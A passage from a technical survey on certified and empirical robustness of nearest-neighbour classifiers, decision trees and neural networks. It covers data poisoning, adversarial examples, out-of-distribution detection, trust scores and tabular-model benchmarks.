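Bad data often come from merging databases rather than from an attacker, and a certificate can then use the structure of the errors. Fan and Koutris (2022), in *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, consider tables that break a known rule, such as "each customer has one date of birth". A repair deletes just enough records to satisfy the rule. A prediction is certain if the classifier gives the same label whichever repair it uses as training data.

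In their example, six records lie near an input, listed here from closest to farthest.

| Record | Label | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |

A repair keeps one record from each conflicting pair, so there are four repairs. Under 3-NN, label 0 gets two of the three votes in all four, so the prediction is certain. The prediction can't be certified from the plain vote count, because the three closest records split 2 to 1 and one arbitrary change could flip the label.

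There can be exponentially many repairs, but with a single rule of this kind a program can check the prediction in time proportional to the size of the data. With several rules, the check takes polynomial time if, for any two rules, the determining fields of one include all those of the other, as with "customer and date determine the amount" and "customer determines the address". If the rules are not nested like this, the problem is coNP-complete even for 1-NN. *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) uses a similar test on data with missing values to guide manual cleaning.

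### Why trees have no such count

A large majority in a decision tree's leaf does not certify that the prediction will withstand corrupted training data. A leaf may hold 500 legitimate payments and no fraudulent ones, but changing one point anywhere in the training set can alter which payments reach that leaf. As in the earlier example of instability, one point can decide between two root splits with nearly equal scores, and every split below the root can then change too.

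Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, show how to prove that corrupted training data could not have changed a tree's prediction. They assume that an attacker has added at most n of the training points, so removing some set of up to n points would leave only the genuine data. Fitting a tree to every dataset that could remain is usually impossible, because there are too many: about 10²³ for 1,000 points and n = 10.

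Their tool, Antidote, uses abstract interpretation to fit all these trees at once. It represents all the possible data sets by the stored points and the number n, then follows the input down the tree.

1. For each candidate split, compute the lowest and highest impurity that up to n removals could produce.
2. Keep every split that might be the best for some choice of removals.
3. For each of these splits, keep only the training points on the input's side.
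4. Repeat down to the chosen depth, then compute a range for each label's share of the remaining points. If one label's lowest share exceeds every other label's highest share, the prediction is stable.

Drews and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points on a line, coloured white or black. The best split is x ≤ 10, which puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right. Removing up to two points gives 92 possible data sets, and this split is the best for all of them. An input of 5 falls on the left, where five to seven white points remain out of seven to nine in total. The white share is therefore at least 5/9 and the black share at most 2/7, so the label is white in all 92 cases. The true minimum for white is 5/7, because removing two white points also reduces the total, but the looser bound of 5/9 is enough to show that the label cannot change.

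The bounds can become much looser when several splits remain possible. Suppose nine points are left, at most one is bad, and an input with x = 4 might go left at a split on x ≤ 4 or right at a split on x ≤ 3. Each of these branches has five points. Merging the two possibilities into one description produces all nine points with up to five removed, which includes many data sets that could never occur. Antidote can keep the possibilities separate instead, but this takes more time and memory.

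On MNIST images of 1 and 7, with 13,007 training images, Antidote proved 38 of 100 predictions stable for trees of depth two when up to 64 training images might be bad. Proofs took about 13 minutes on average. With pixels reduced to black or white and trees of depth three, it proved 52 predictions stable when it kept the possibilities separate and 15 when it merged them. With the original grey levels at depth three, it ran out of time on every image when it kept the possibilities separate, even with far fewer bad points. A failed proof does not show that a prediction is unstable, so these figures reflect the limits of the tool more than how easy trees are to poison.

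### Training trees on separate parts of the data

In an ordinary random forest, each training point appears in about 63% of the bootstrap samples. One bad point can therefore influence most of the trees, so voting does not solve the problem.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) train each voter on a separate part of the data. They assign each point to a part using a hash function, which computes a fixed number from the point's features and label. Adding or deleting a point then changes only one part and at most one vote, however unstable the tree fitted to that part is. Cutting a sorted list into equal blocks would not work, since one added point could shift others into new blocks. The fitting method must also be deterministic, so any random choices need a fixed seed.

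If 101 such trees vote 80 to 21, up to 29 additions or deletions cannot flip the result. Altering a point can move it from one part to another and change two votes, so the guarantee covers only up to 14 alterations. It also requires each tree to learn from about 1% of the data.

The size of this drawback depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificate by assigning each training point to several voters in a controlled way.

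Much larger gains may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs at least n clean points, a training set of N points can tolerate at most on the order of N/n bad points. Partitioning would then be within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the voters use the most data-efficient method. According to *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), nobody had yet designed a training method specifically to protect tree ensembles from poisoning, although general methods like partitioning apply to them.

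### Certifying that a label is correct

All these certificates concern stability, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every payment legitimate is unaffected by poisoning but misses every fraud. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) seek a guarantee that the label is correct.

A robustly reliable learner gives each input a label y and a corruption level c. The label must be correct whenever two conditions hold:

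- the true labelling rule belongs to a class of rules chosen in advance;
- the attacker has corrupted at most a share c of the training points.

If the learner cannot give a guarantee at any level, it abstains. The first condition makes the guarantee possible. The true rule labels every genuine point correctly, so it can disagree with the stored data only at corrupted points. If all the rules in the class that misclassify at most a share c of the stored points agree on the input's label, that label must be the true one.

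Suppose 100 payments have amounts from 1 to 100, those up to 50 have label 0, and the rest have label 1. The class consists of all rules that predict 1 above some threshold. A rule that gives label 0 to a payment of 60.5 must misclassify the ten payments from 51 to 60. Label 1 is therefore correct if at most nine of the 100 points are corrupt. For a payment of 52.5, label 1 is guaranteed to be correct only if at most one point is corrupt.

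Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give this guarantee on a larger set of inputs. For linear rules in nine dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a ball and enough training data, the guarantee covers over 80% of inputs when 1% of the data are corrupt. They also give a guarantee for when no rule in the class is perfect, but it is weaker because the learner can be wrong about an input if every low-error rule is wrong about it.

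Nearest-neighbour classifiers don't fit this definition directly, because they can represent almost any labelling. If the class contains every possible rule, for any new input one perfect rule gives label 0 and another gives label 1, so the learner must always abstain. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* replaces the restricted class with an assumption about how far the true boundary is from the input.

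Suppose an attacker added at most one of the points in the eight-point data, and consider the input (2, 3.4). C and D have label 0 and are both 1.08 away. At least one of them is genuine, so if the input's true label were 1, the boundary would be within 1.08 of it. If its true label is 0, the boundary can be up to 4.02 away, the distance to H, because E could be the bad point. So if the true boundary is more than 1.08 away, label 0 is correct.

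With two classes and at most b added points, choosing the label that allows the more distant boundary gives exactly the (2b + 1)-NN prediction. Here b = 1, so the prediction is that of 3-NN, whose 2 to 1 vote has no stability certificate. The new guarantee is possible because it concerns only the stored data and relies on an assumption about the boundary that the data cannot confirm. Accidental labelling errors also count towards b.

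A second version assumes a minimum gap between the classes and uses the matching method from adversarial pruning. In the earlier line example, class A has points at 0 and 0.2, class B has points at 0.3 and 0.9, and the required gap is 0.4. Labelling a new input at 0.25 as A requires deleting one point, at 0.3, to restore the gap, while labelling it B requires deleting two, at 0 and 0.2. Label A is correct if the attacker added at most one point and the true classes, including the new input, are at least 0.4 apart. As with pruning, the problem becomes NP-hard with three or more classes.

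## Using nearest neighbours on a neural network's features

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing. If a picture of a fence has alternating black and white columns one pixel wide, shifting the image sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere, although the fence is the same. This helps to explain why k-NN on raw pixels does well on MNIST, where the digits are centred and similar in size, but badly on CIFAR-10.

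Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called features. After training, images of the same class tend to have similar features in the later layers, so searching for neighbours by these features finds more relevant images than searching by raw pixels. Several researchers hoped that k-NN on these features would be as accurate as the network and harder to fool.

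### Deep k-NN and its credibility score

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches for an image's neighbours at every layer of the network. An adversarial image looks like its true class at the input and like the wrong class at the output, so its neighbours must change class somewhere in between. Deep k-NN measures this disagreement between layers.

1. Find the k training images with the most similar features to the input at each layer.
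2. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
3. Compute the same count for a calibration set of held-out images, using their true labels.
4. For each possible label of the input, find the share of calibration images with a count at least as high. Predict the label with the largest share. That share is the prediction's credibility.

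Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10. A new image of a digit has these neighbours:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled 6 | Neighbours labelled 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |

Six of the 15 neighbours have labels other than 5, and two of the ten calibration images have a count of 6 or more, so label 5 gets a score of 0.2. Nine neighbours have labels other than 6, and only one calibration image has a count of 9 or more, so label 6 gets 0.1. Deep k-NN therefore predicts 5, with a credibility of only 0.2. If all 15 neighbours had been 6s, label 6 would have had a credibility of 1.

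Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 calibration images for MNIST. Their method's accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 99.2% for the network alone. On pictures of letters, which the network was not trained on, the average credibility was 6%, while the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 33%. Some test images that the method seemed to misclassify with high credibility turned out to be mislabelled in the data set.

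Deep k-NN also recovered some accuracy on adversarial examples made for the network. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4% under an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, but only to 16.8% under an iterated gradient attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.25. The smallest-change attack left more of the neighbours in the correct class.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack that, unlike the earlier ones, took the neighbours into account. It changed an image to make its first-layer features resemble those of one image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0% of SVHN's house-number images with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful attacks had often altered what a person would see in the image.

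### Attacking every layer at once

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, change the neighbours' vote by moving the input's features towards those of 75 training images of another class at all layers at once. This is more efficient than matching a single image at a single layer. As in the gradient attack on ordinary k-NN, they replace the vote with a smooth penalty, but here they backpropagate its gradient through the network to the pixels.

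Their copy of the MNIST classifier was 98.83% accurate on ordinary images. With ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2, its accuracy was 88.91% under the older attack and 17.44% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 rejected most of the new adversarial examples, but 28% of those at size 0.2 and 43% at size 0.3 still passed, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 91.15%. Most of that loss of accuracy follows from how the score is defined, because if new images resemble the calibration images, up to about a tenth of them will have a true label that scores below 0.1.

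This attack did not try to raise credibility, so in 2020 Sitawarin and Wagner tried to raise it with their stronger attack. Changing the label required an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.75, while reaching a credibility of at least 0.275 required 3.39 and reaching 1 required 4.03. Perturbations that large were clearly visible. Credibility therefore seems to make attacks on MNIST harder, although a better search might find smaller perturbations.

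### Why the features set the limit

k-NN on features can resist a change in the pixels only if the features do not move too far. Let a and b be the distances, now measured in the features, to the nearest training points of the predicted class and of any other class. If a pixel change can move the features by at most L times its own size, the half-gap certificate for 1-NN becomes

(b − a) / (2L).

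If b − a = 4, the certified change is 2 when L = 1 but only 0.08 when L = 26. Large gaps between classes in the features therefore guarantee little robustness if the network also magnifies small changes.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, measured this magnification for several MNIST networks. The table gives the magnification for tiny changes in the worst direction, averaged over test images, and the average ℓ2 change their attack needed to fool k-NN with k = 75.

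| Features | Accuracy | Magnification | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 94.6% | 1 | 3.14 |
| Ordinary network | 98.7% | 26.2 | 2.11 |
| Network trained to cluster each class | 99.4% | 37.8 | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder (trained to reproduce its input) | 95.1% | 1.5 | 3.07 |
| Adversarially trained network | 97.3% | 1.8 | 3.04 |

The network with the tightest clusters was the most accurate and the easiest to fool. But magnification is only a rough guide to robustness, because doubling every feature would double both the magnification and the gaps and leave robustness unchanged. A variational autoencoder, a related type of network, had a magnification of only 2.1, yet a change of just 2.09 was enough to fool it.

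One can also train a network so that L is provably at most 1. Sitawarin and Wagner did this with an autoencoder and certified 80% of MNIST predictions against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, using the first layer's features. They could certify only 27% using the narrowest layer's features, because the gaps between classes had shrunk by that layer. Plain 1-NN on pixels certified 81%, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower.

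### Neighbours in adversarially trained features

Adversarial training reduces the magnification, so it should give k-NN better features. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this on CIFAR-10 in the same paper. For an ordinary network, using k-NN on the features reduced the average ℓ2 change needed to cause a misclassification from 0.21 to 0.14. For an adversarially trained network, it increased this average from 1.24 to 2.30, while accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%.

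But they had to use different attacks on the networks and k-NN, and the attack on k-NN may have been weaker. The 2020 attack gave a less favourable result on MNIST. These are the average ℓ2 changes it needed to fool the k-NN methods, alongside the results of a standard gradient attack on the networks alone.

| Classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
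| Deep k-NN on all layers | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| k-NN on the last convolutional layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |

With the older attack, the bottom-right figure was 2.93, which would have made k-NN look slightly more robust than the network alone. The CIFAR-10 result predates the stronger attack, so its large gain may also be overstated.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, developed another attack and used it to train a defence. For each class, they take the input's average similarity to the K closest training points of that class. They convert these averages to positive scores with an exponential and define the loss as

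−log(score of the true class / sum of all scores).

If the average similarities are 2 for the true class and 1 for the only other class, the loss is 0.31. If an attacker makes the two similarities equal, the loss rises to 0.69. The attacker changes the pixels to raise this loss, and the defence is to train the network to keep it low under attack.

On CIFAR-10, k-NN on one middle layer of an adversarially trained network was 60.7% accurate under an earlier attack by Sitawarin and Wagner and 35.1% accurate under the new one, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 of 255 colour levels. The 50 nearest neighbours all shared one label for 87% of the inputs on which the attack failed, compared with 23% of those on which it succeeded.

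The next table shows how much the defence adds to ordinary adversarial training. It gives k-NN accuracy under the new attack and network accuracy under a standard gradient attack. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Classifier and data | Adversarial training | With the neighbour loss added |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN on two layers, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 45.9% |
| Network's own output, CIFAR-10 | 31.7% | 40.4% |
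| k-NN on two layers, Imagenette | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Network's own output, Imagenette | 19.6% | 29.9% |

The neighbour loss improved the network's own output more than it improved k-NN, which suggests that its main benefit is better features. k-NN is still more accurate in each pair, but that advantage is uncertain because the attacks differ.

### Searching billions of images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, assume that an attack pushes an image away from the set of natural images. Their system finds the suspicious image's 50 nearest neighbours in a huge collection of web images, runs the network on those neighbours instead of the image, and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

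The defence was tested on ImageNet against perturbations whose ℓ2 norm was 6% of the image's. The attacker knew the network but not the defence.

| Images searched | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 76.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet training set, 1.3 million | 47.1% | 28.6% |
| Random web images, 50 billion | 67.6% | 42.7% |
| Web images with relevant hashtags, 1 billion | 68.1% | 46.2% |

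Each doubling of the collection raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points. The relevance of the images also mattered, since one billion chosen images gave better results than 50 billion random ones, although the larger collection also used more heavily compressed features. Features from earlier layers lost less accuracy as attacks grew stronger, but they were less accurate to begin with.

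Much of this protection depends on keeping the image collection secret. When the attacker had the same collection and aimed to move the image's features away from those of its neighbours, the defence provided only limited robustness. Accuracy fell quickly as the attacker's collection overlapped more with the defender's. Dubey and colleagues consider the defence practical because few attackers could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. That may be true when the collection is private, but not when it is a public training set. In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked a small version of the defence on MNIST and fooled it with an average ℓ2 change of 1.26, less than the 1.40 needed for the network alone. They did not test the ImageNet version.

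### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Neighbours are more useful for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. A network trained to classify animals will label a picture of a lorry as some animal, often with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) flags an input if its k-th nearest training point is too far away, measured in the features of the network's second-to-last layer. The threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass, so choosing it requires no unfamiliar examples. If 95 of 100 familiar images have a k-th neighbour within 0.40, the threshold is 0.40, and the detector flags a new image whose k-th neighbour is 0.55 away.

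The method works well only after scaling every feature vector to length 1. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors, which can put them farther from the training data than unfamiliar ones. Suppose a training vector has length 10. A familiar vector of length 10 at an angle of 70° to it is 11.5 away, while an unfamiliar vector of length 2 at 90° is only 10.2 away. After scaling, the distances are 1.15 and 1.41, so the familiar vector is closer, as it should be. On ImageNet, scaling reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted by 61 percentage points.

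The table gives that share for several detectors, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance assumes the features of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution. Contrastive training moves the features of images in the same class closer together.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Network's highest probability | 57.7% | 67.0% |
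| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| k-th neighbour | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, contrastive training | 16.5% | 63.2% |
| k-th neighbour, contrastive training | 11.1% | 38.5% |

The ImageNet averages combine very different results. Without contrastive training, the neighbour method accepted only 10.9% of texture photographs but 78.2% of scenes from the Places collection. Using the network's highest probability did better on Places, accepting 74.0%. The neighbour method needs little computation. With contrastive training, searching a random 1% of the training images, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, raised the average acceptance rate only to 39.2%.

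Researchers still use this detector, as in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), where the user chooses the threshold. Large networks trained on varied images now provide ready-made features. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that, without further training, the features of one such network, DINOv2, worked better for detection than those of other general-purpose vision networks. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of four test sets. Nearest neighbours can also locate a fault within an image. The detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) stores patches from a few normal images and scores each patch of a new image by its distance to the closest stored patch.

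These results concern inputs that are unfamiliar by accident. Sun and colleagues prove that their threshold matches the best possible rule for the estimated densities if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing an input whose features fall inside a dense region. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, showed that small pixel changes could make familiar images look unfamiliar, and unfamiliar images look familiar, to strong detectors, including Mahalanobis distance and one based on CLIP. The k-th neighbour distance, which Fort's results do not cover, depends on the same kind of features and probably has the same weakness. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks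 for these detectors include only natural changes, so a high score on them is not evidence that a detector resists attack.

### Trust scores

An input can resemble the training data and still get the wrong label. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, use neighbours to judge whether to believe a particular prediction. Their trust score is

(distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one) / (distance to the predicted class).

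A score below 1 is a warning, because another class is closer. To limit the influence of stray points, the method can first remove a chosen share of each class's training points, starting with those in the sparsest regions.

In the eight-point data set, the tree gives label 0 to the input (2, 3.4). The nearest points with that label are 1.08 away, and E, with label 1, is 0.6 away, so the trust score is 0.56. E is far from the other points with label 1, so a filter allowed to remove up to a quarter of each class removes only E. The nearest point with label 1 is then H, 4.02 away, and the score rises to 3.7. The 1-NN prediction of label 1 has a filtered score of 0.27, which correctly indicates that the prediction is doubtful.

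The score works with any classifier, including a forest or a neural network. Jiang and colleagues found that it identified correct predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did when the data had a small or moderate number of features. High-dimensional data were harder, and the results depended on where they measured distances. Measuring them in later layers of a network generally worked better than in earlier ones.

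They also prove that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. Agreement does not guarantee a correct prediction, because even the Bayes optimal classifier is often wrong where both labels are about equally likely. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) therefore combines information from the neighbours with the classifier's own output instead of relying on distances alone.

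The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who moves the features. If an attack places an image's features 0.5 from the wrong class and 2 from the true one, the wrong prediction gets a trust score of 4. Measuring the distances in a separate network's features would force the attacker to fool both networks. But adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so even then a high score would be weak evidence that the image hadn't been attacked.

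## Deciding between a local classifier and a neural network

For photographs, a neural network should usually make the prediction. Nearest neighbours on raw pixels need far too many training images, and trees that test single pixels recognise photographs poorly even without an attack. Nearest neighbours are more useful for checking the network's features. For tables of payments, patients or loan applications, either kind of classifier may be the better choice, depending on five questions that are best asked in this order.

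1. Does anyone gain from a wrong prediction? If nobody does, accuracy and cost can decide.
2. Which features can that person change, and at what cost? If the other features predict well enough by themselves, fit the model on those alone.
3. Does the user need a proof of robustness? Exact methods exist for 1-NN and for tree ensembles of modest size.
4. How many labelled rows are there, and will new inputs come from the same sources? Pretrained networks are the best starting point up to about 100,000 rows. For larger tables, or for predictions about new hospitals or countries, tuned trees and ordinary networks deserve a trial too.
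5. How much may each prediction cost?

### Accuracy on tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on 51 data sets, selected from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. It tries most methods with their default settings and 200 random ones, and compares these settings by cross-validation. Averaging several tuned versions of a method usually gives the best results. The ranking uses Elo scores, as in chess. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win 91% of their comparisons, and a random forest with default settings has a score of 1,000.

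In 2025, boosted trees were still competitive and pretrained networks led only on small data sets, but pretrained networks have since overtaken boosted trees. Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, trained their largest model on well over 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table, the model takes the labelled rows and an unlabelled row as input and predicts the missing label without further fitting.

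*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the October 2026 standings of 99 entries on the 51 data sets, 38 of which are classification tasks. The last column is the average share of a method's error that the best entry on each data set would have avoided. "Tuned" means tuned and averaged.

| Method | Elo | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo Tabular, largest model (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4% |
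| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 8% |
| RealMLP, an ordinary network, tuned | 1,476 | 15% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees, tuned | 1,410 | 17% |
| ModernNCA, learned neighbours, tuned | 1,367 | 18% |
| XGBoost, boosted trees, tuned | 1,359 | 18% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,173 | 23% |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 28% |
| k-NN, tuned | 993 | 29% |
| k-NN, default | 631 | 47% |

TabPFN-3.5's lead of 449 Elo points over LightGBM implies that it wins about 93% of their comparisons. But Elo is based on how often a model wins, not by how much, and the margins can be modest. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost.

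Default k-NN ranks last of all 99 entries, and tuning only brings it level with an untuned forest. ModernNCA also predicts from neighbours, but it measures distance in features learned by a network, and it scores slightly higher than XGBoost. Most of k-NN's weakness on tables therefore probably comes from its distance measure, not its reliance on neighbours. The pretrained networks may work in a similar way. Cheng and colleagues summarise the mechanistic study as finding that networks of quite different design all predict by making simple similarity comparisons between rows.

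TabArena includes only tasks where a random split into training and test data is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026) uses fraud detection to show why this matters. An investigator looking for undetected fraud among last year's payments can test a model on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones, because a random split would let the model train on payments made after those it is tested on. On two data sets with grouped records, splitting at random when whole groups should have been held out drastically changed the ranking of the models.

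The same paper compares 11 models on 142 data sets, including tables with up to a million training rows. Tuned trees and ordinary networks still did better than pretrained networks on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on predictions for groups absent from the training data. Once the analysis accounted for those two conditions, time order and the number of features made no significant difference. In September, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported a smaller gap. Tuned ordinary networks still scored highest on large, grouped and time-ordered data, ahead of boosted trees, but TabPFN-3.5 matched those networks below 100,000 rows. By late October, Kumo Tabular led the whole benchmark with 1,429 points, against 1,225 for RealMLP and 1,150 for LightGBM, on a scale where default XGBoost has 1,000. Its lowest ranks were again on grouped data and very large tables. Boosted trees can still score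 highest on individual data sets, but they no longer lead either benchmark.

Neural networks can now also be a good choice for tables with many features and few examples. Kumo Tabular also ranks first on a set of biomedical tables with a median of 546 rows and 12,968 features, although it was trained on artificial tables with at most 100 columns. Plain k-NN is a poor choice for such data unless most of the features are relevant.

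Boosted trees still need less computation to make predictions. A model with 500 trees of depth six makes at most 3,000 comparisons per input, however many rows it learned from. Kumo Tabular uses its training rows for every prediction, as k-NN does, so the computation per prediction grows in proportion to their number. Initially processing the training rows takes time that grows with the square of their number. A graphics processor can often handle this work, and Prior Labs reports prediction times well under a second once the program has stored the results for the training rows. A bank that scores thousands of payments a second should measure the computation required before choosing.

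### Which changes an attacker can make

The usual robustness radius assumes that every feature can change independently and counts changes to each feature equally. Real attackers face other limits, so attacks on credit and fraud models need bounds on each feature and a check that the altered record is possible, as *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) points out.

Suppose someone applies for an interest-free loan of 12,000 over 24 months, with a monthly instalment of 500. The applicant opened a first credit account 118 months ago and has an income of 38,000. A decision tree approves an application if the first account is at least 120 months old, the instalment is at most 450, or the income is at least 50,000, so it rejects this one. The features range up to 200 months for the age of the first account, 2,000 for the instalment, 20,000 for the loan and 150,000 for income,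 and the lender offers terms only in whole years.

| Limits on the attacker | Smallest change that wins approval | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| None | Credit history longer by 2 months | 0.010 |
| Credit history fixed | Instalment lower by 50, same loan and term | 0.025 |
| Instalment must also match loan and term | Loan smaller by 1,200, instalment lower by 50 | 0.060 |
| Loan amount fixed as well | Income overstated by 12,000 | 0.080 |

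Each limit removes some of the attacker's options, so the radius can only stay the same or grow. Here it becomes eight times as large for the same tree, so ignoring the limits can make a model look less robust than it is.

Unequal costs can have the opposite effect. If the lender doesn't check incomes, overstating income costs the applicant nothing, while asking for a smaller loan means borrowing 1,200 less. Overstating income, the largest change in the table, is then the cheapest attack. A test that held the loan amount fixed and allowed every other feature to change by up to 0.07 would miss it. Each feature should therefore have its own limit and cost, and the radius should be measured by the total cost of the attack.

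Attack programs need the same rules. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) ran black-box attacks on 1,000 records with and without those rules. One feature, State, takes one of several named values. Changing it in every record would alter the counts of these values by at most 2,000 in total, since each record leaves one value and joins another. The unconstrained attack exceeded that limit, so it must have produced invalid values. The constrained attack produced valid records and took little extra time.

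### Comparing robustness under equal attacks

A weak attack can make a neural network look more robust than a forest when it is less so. Suppose the average robustness radius is 0.10 for the forest and 0.08 for the network. An exact search finds 0.10 for the forest, but a weak attack on the network finds only changes averaging 0.15. The 2016 comparison of seven models on handwritten digits has this problem, because the search was exact for the trees and approximate for the neural network. Gradient attacks can cause the opposite error and make trees look too robust, because these attacks need a gradient and trees don't have one.

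Exact searches for the smallest change that alters each model's prediction would show which model is more robust, but they are rarely feasible for large networks. The next best method is to run the same search on both models, add the strongest attack designed for each, and keep the smallest successful change found for each input. For the network, the size of that change is still only an upper bound on the robustness radius.

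Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) describe a search for adversarial examples in *Boundary on the Table* that works on both kinds of model because it needs only predicted labels. It changes the most influential features until the label flips, then narrows down where the flip occurred. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values, one at a time, as long as the label stays wrong. They report success rates above 90% on trees, transformers and other models.

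Those rates don't show which model is more robust, because almost any classifier can be fooled if the changes to its input are large enough. The sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable either, because the attack weights each feature by its influence on the model under attack. The same change can therefore have different sizes for a forest and a network. A fair comparison has to measure the changes for both models in the same units.

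Averages over successful attacks can also mislead. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation*, the HopSkipJump attack found about four times as many adversarial examples as the older BoundaryAttack, but its median change to the input was larger. If the median covers only successes, the stronger attack may look worse because it also succeeded on the harder inputs.

Studies that apply the same attack to different models give mixed results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares a neural network with kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training points. The attack takes costs into account and follows rules learned from the data. The kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank marketing data, but the network was clearly more robust on census income data. These results cover only the altered records that obeyed the rules, and those records may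 differ between models.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on early pretrained networks on three tasks. The credit data have 28 features and nine rules that link them. The attack follows gradients, repairs each record to obey the rules, and falls back on a slower evolutionary search. With changes of up to 0.5, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFN version 2 and 10.2% for TabICL, another pretrained network. The most robust ordinary network reached 52.6%, and adversarial training raised this to 81.5%. Replacing some of a pretrained network's labelled rows with attacked copies raised its robust accuracy from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing the network.

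Djilani and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks are as easy to fool as trees and other networks, and sometimes easier. Adversarial examples made for the pretrained networks also fooled random forests and XGBoost. But transferred examples are a weak test of a tree, so this doesn't show whether trees or pretrained networks would be more robust under equally strong attacks. The study measures robust accuracy as the share of positive cases that the model still labels positive under attack. A model that labelled everything positive would score 100%, so part of the gain from adversarial training could come from the model predicting positive more often.

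The mechanistic study gave TabPFN and XGBoost the same corrupted training data. TabPFN had a higher average score in every test, but much of that lead existed before the attack. One form of poisoning clearly damaged TabPFN less, lowering its score by 0.026 compared with 0.046 for XGBoost. Another, which targeted the class boundary, damaged them about equally, lowering TabPFN's score by 0.011 and XGBoost's by 0.009.

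None of these studies supports a general ranking of trees and networks by robustness. Which one is more robust can change with the data and the type of attack, so a user who cares about robustness has to test both on their own task.

### What a reviewer can check

A list of neighbours lets a reviewer check whether their stored labels are right, whether they really resemble the case being classified, and whether they all come from one customer. A tree path shows which facts decided a case. If the path contains the conditions "amount above 400" and "account younger than 30 days", a reviewer can ask whether those are sensible grounds for blocking a payment, and whether a fraudster could change them. A forest of 500 trees has 500 paths for each payment, so reviewing paths works only for small models.

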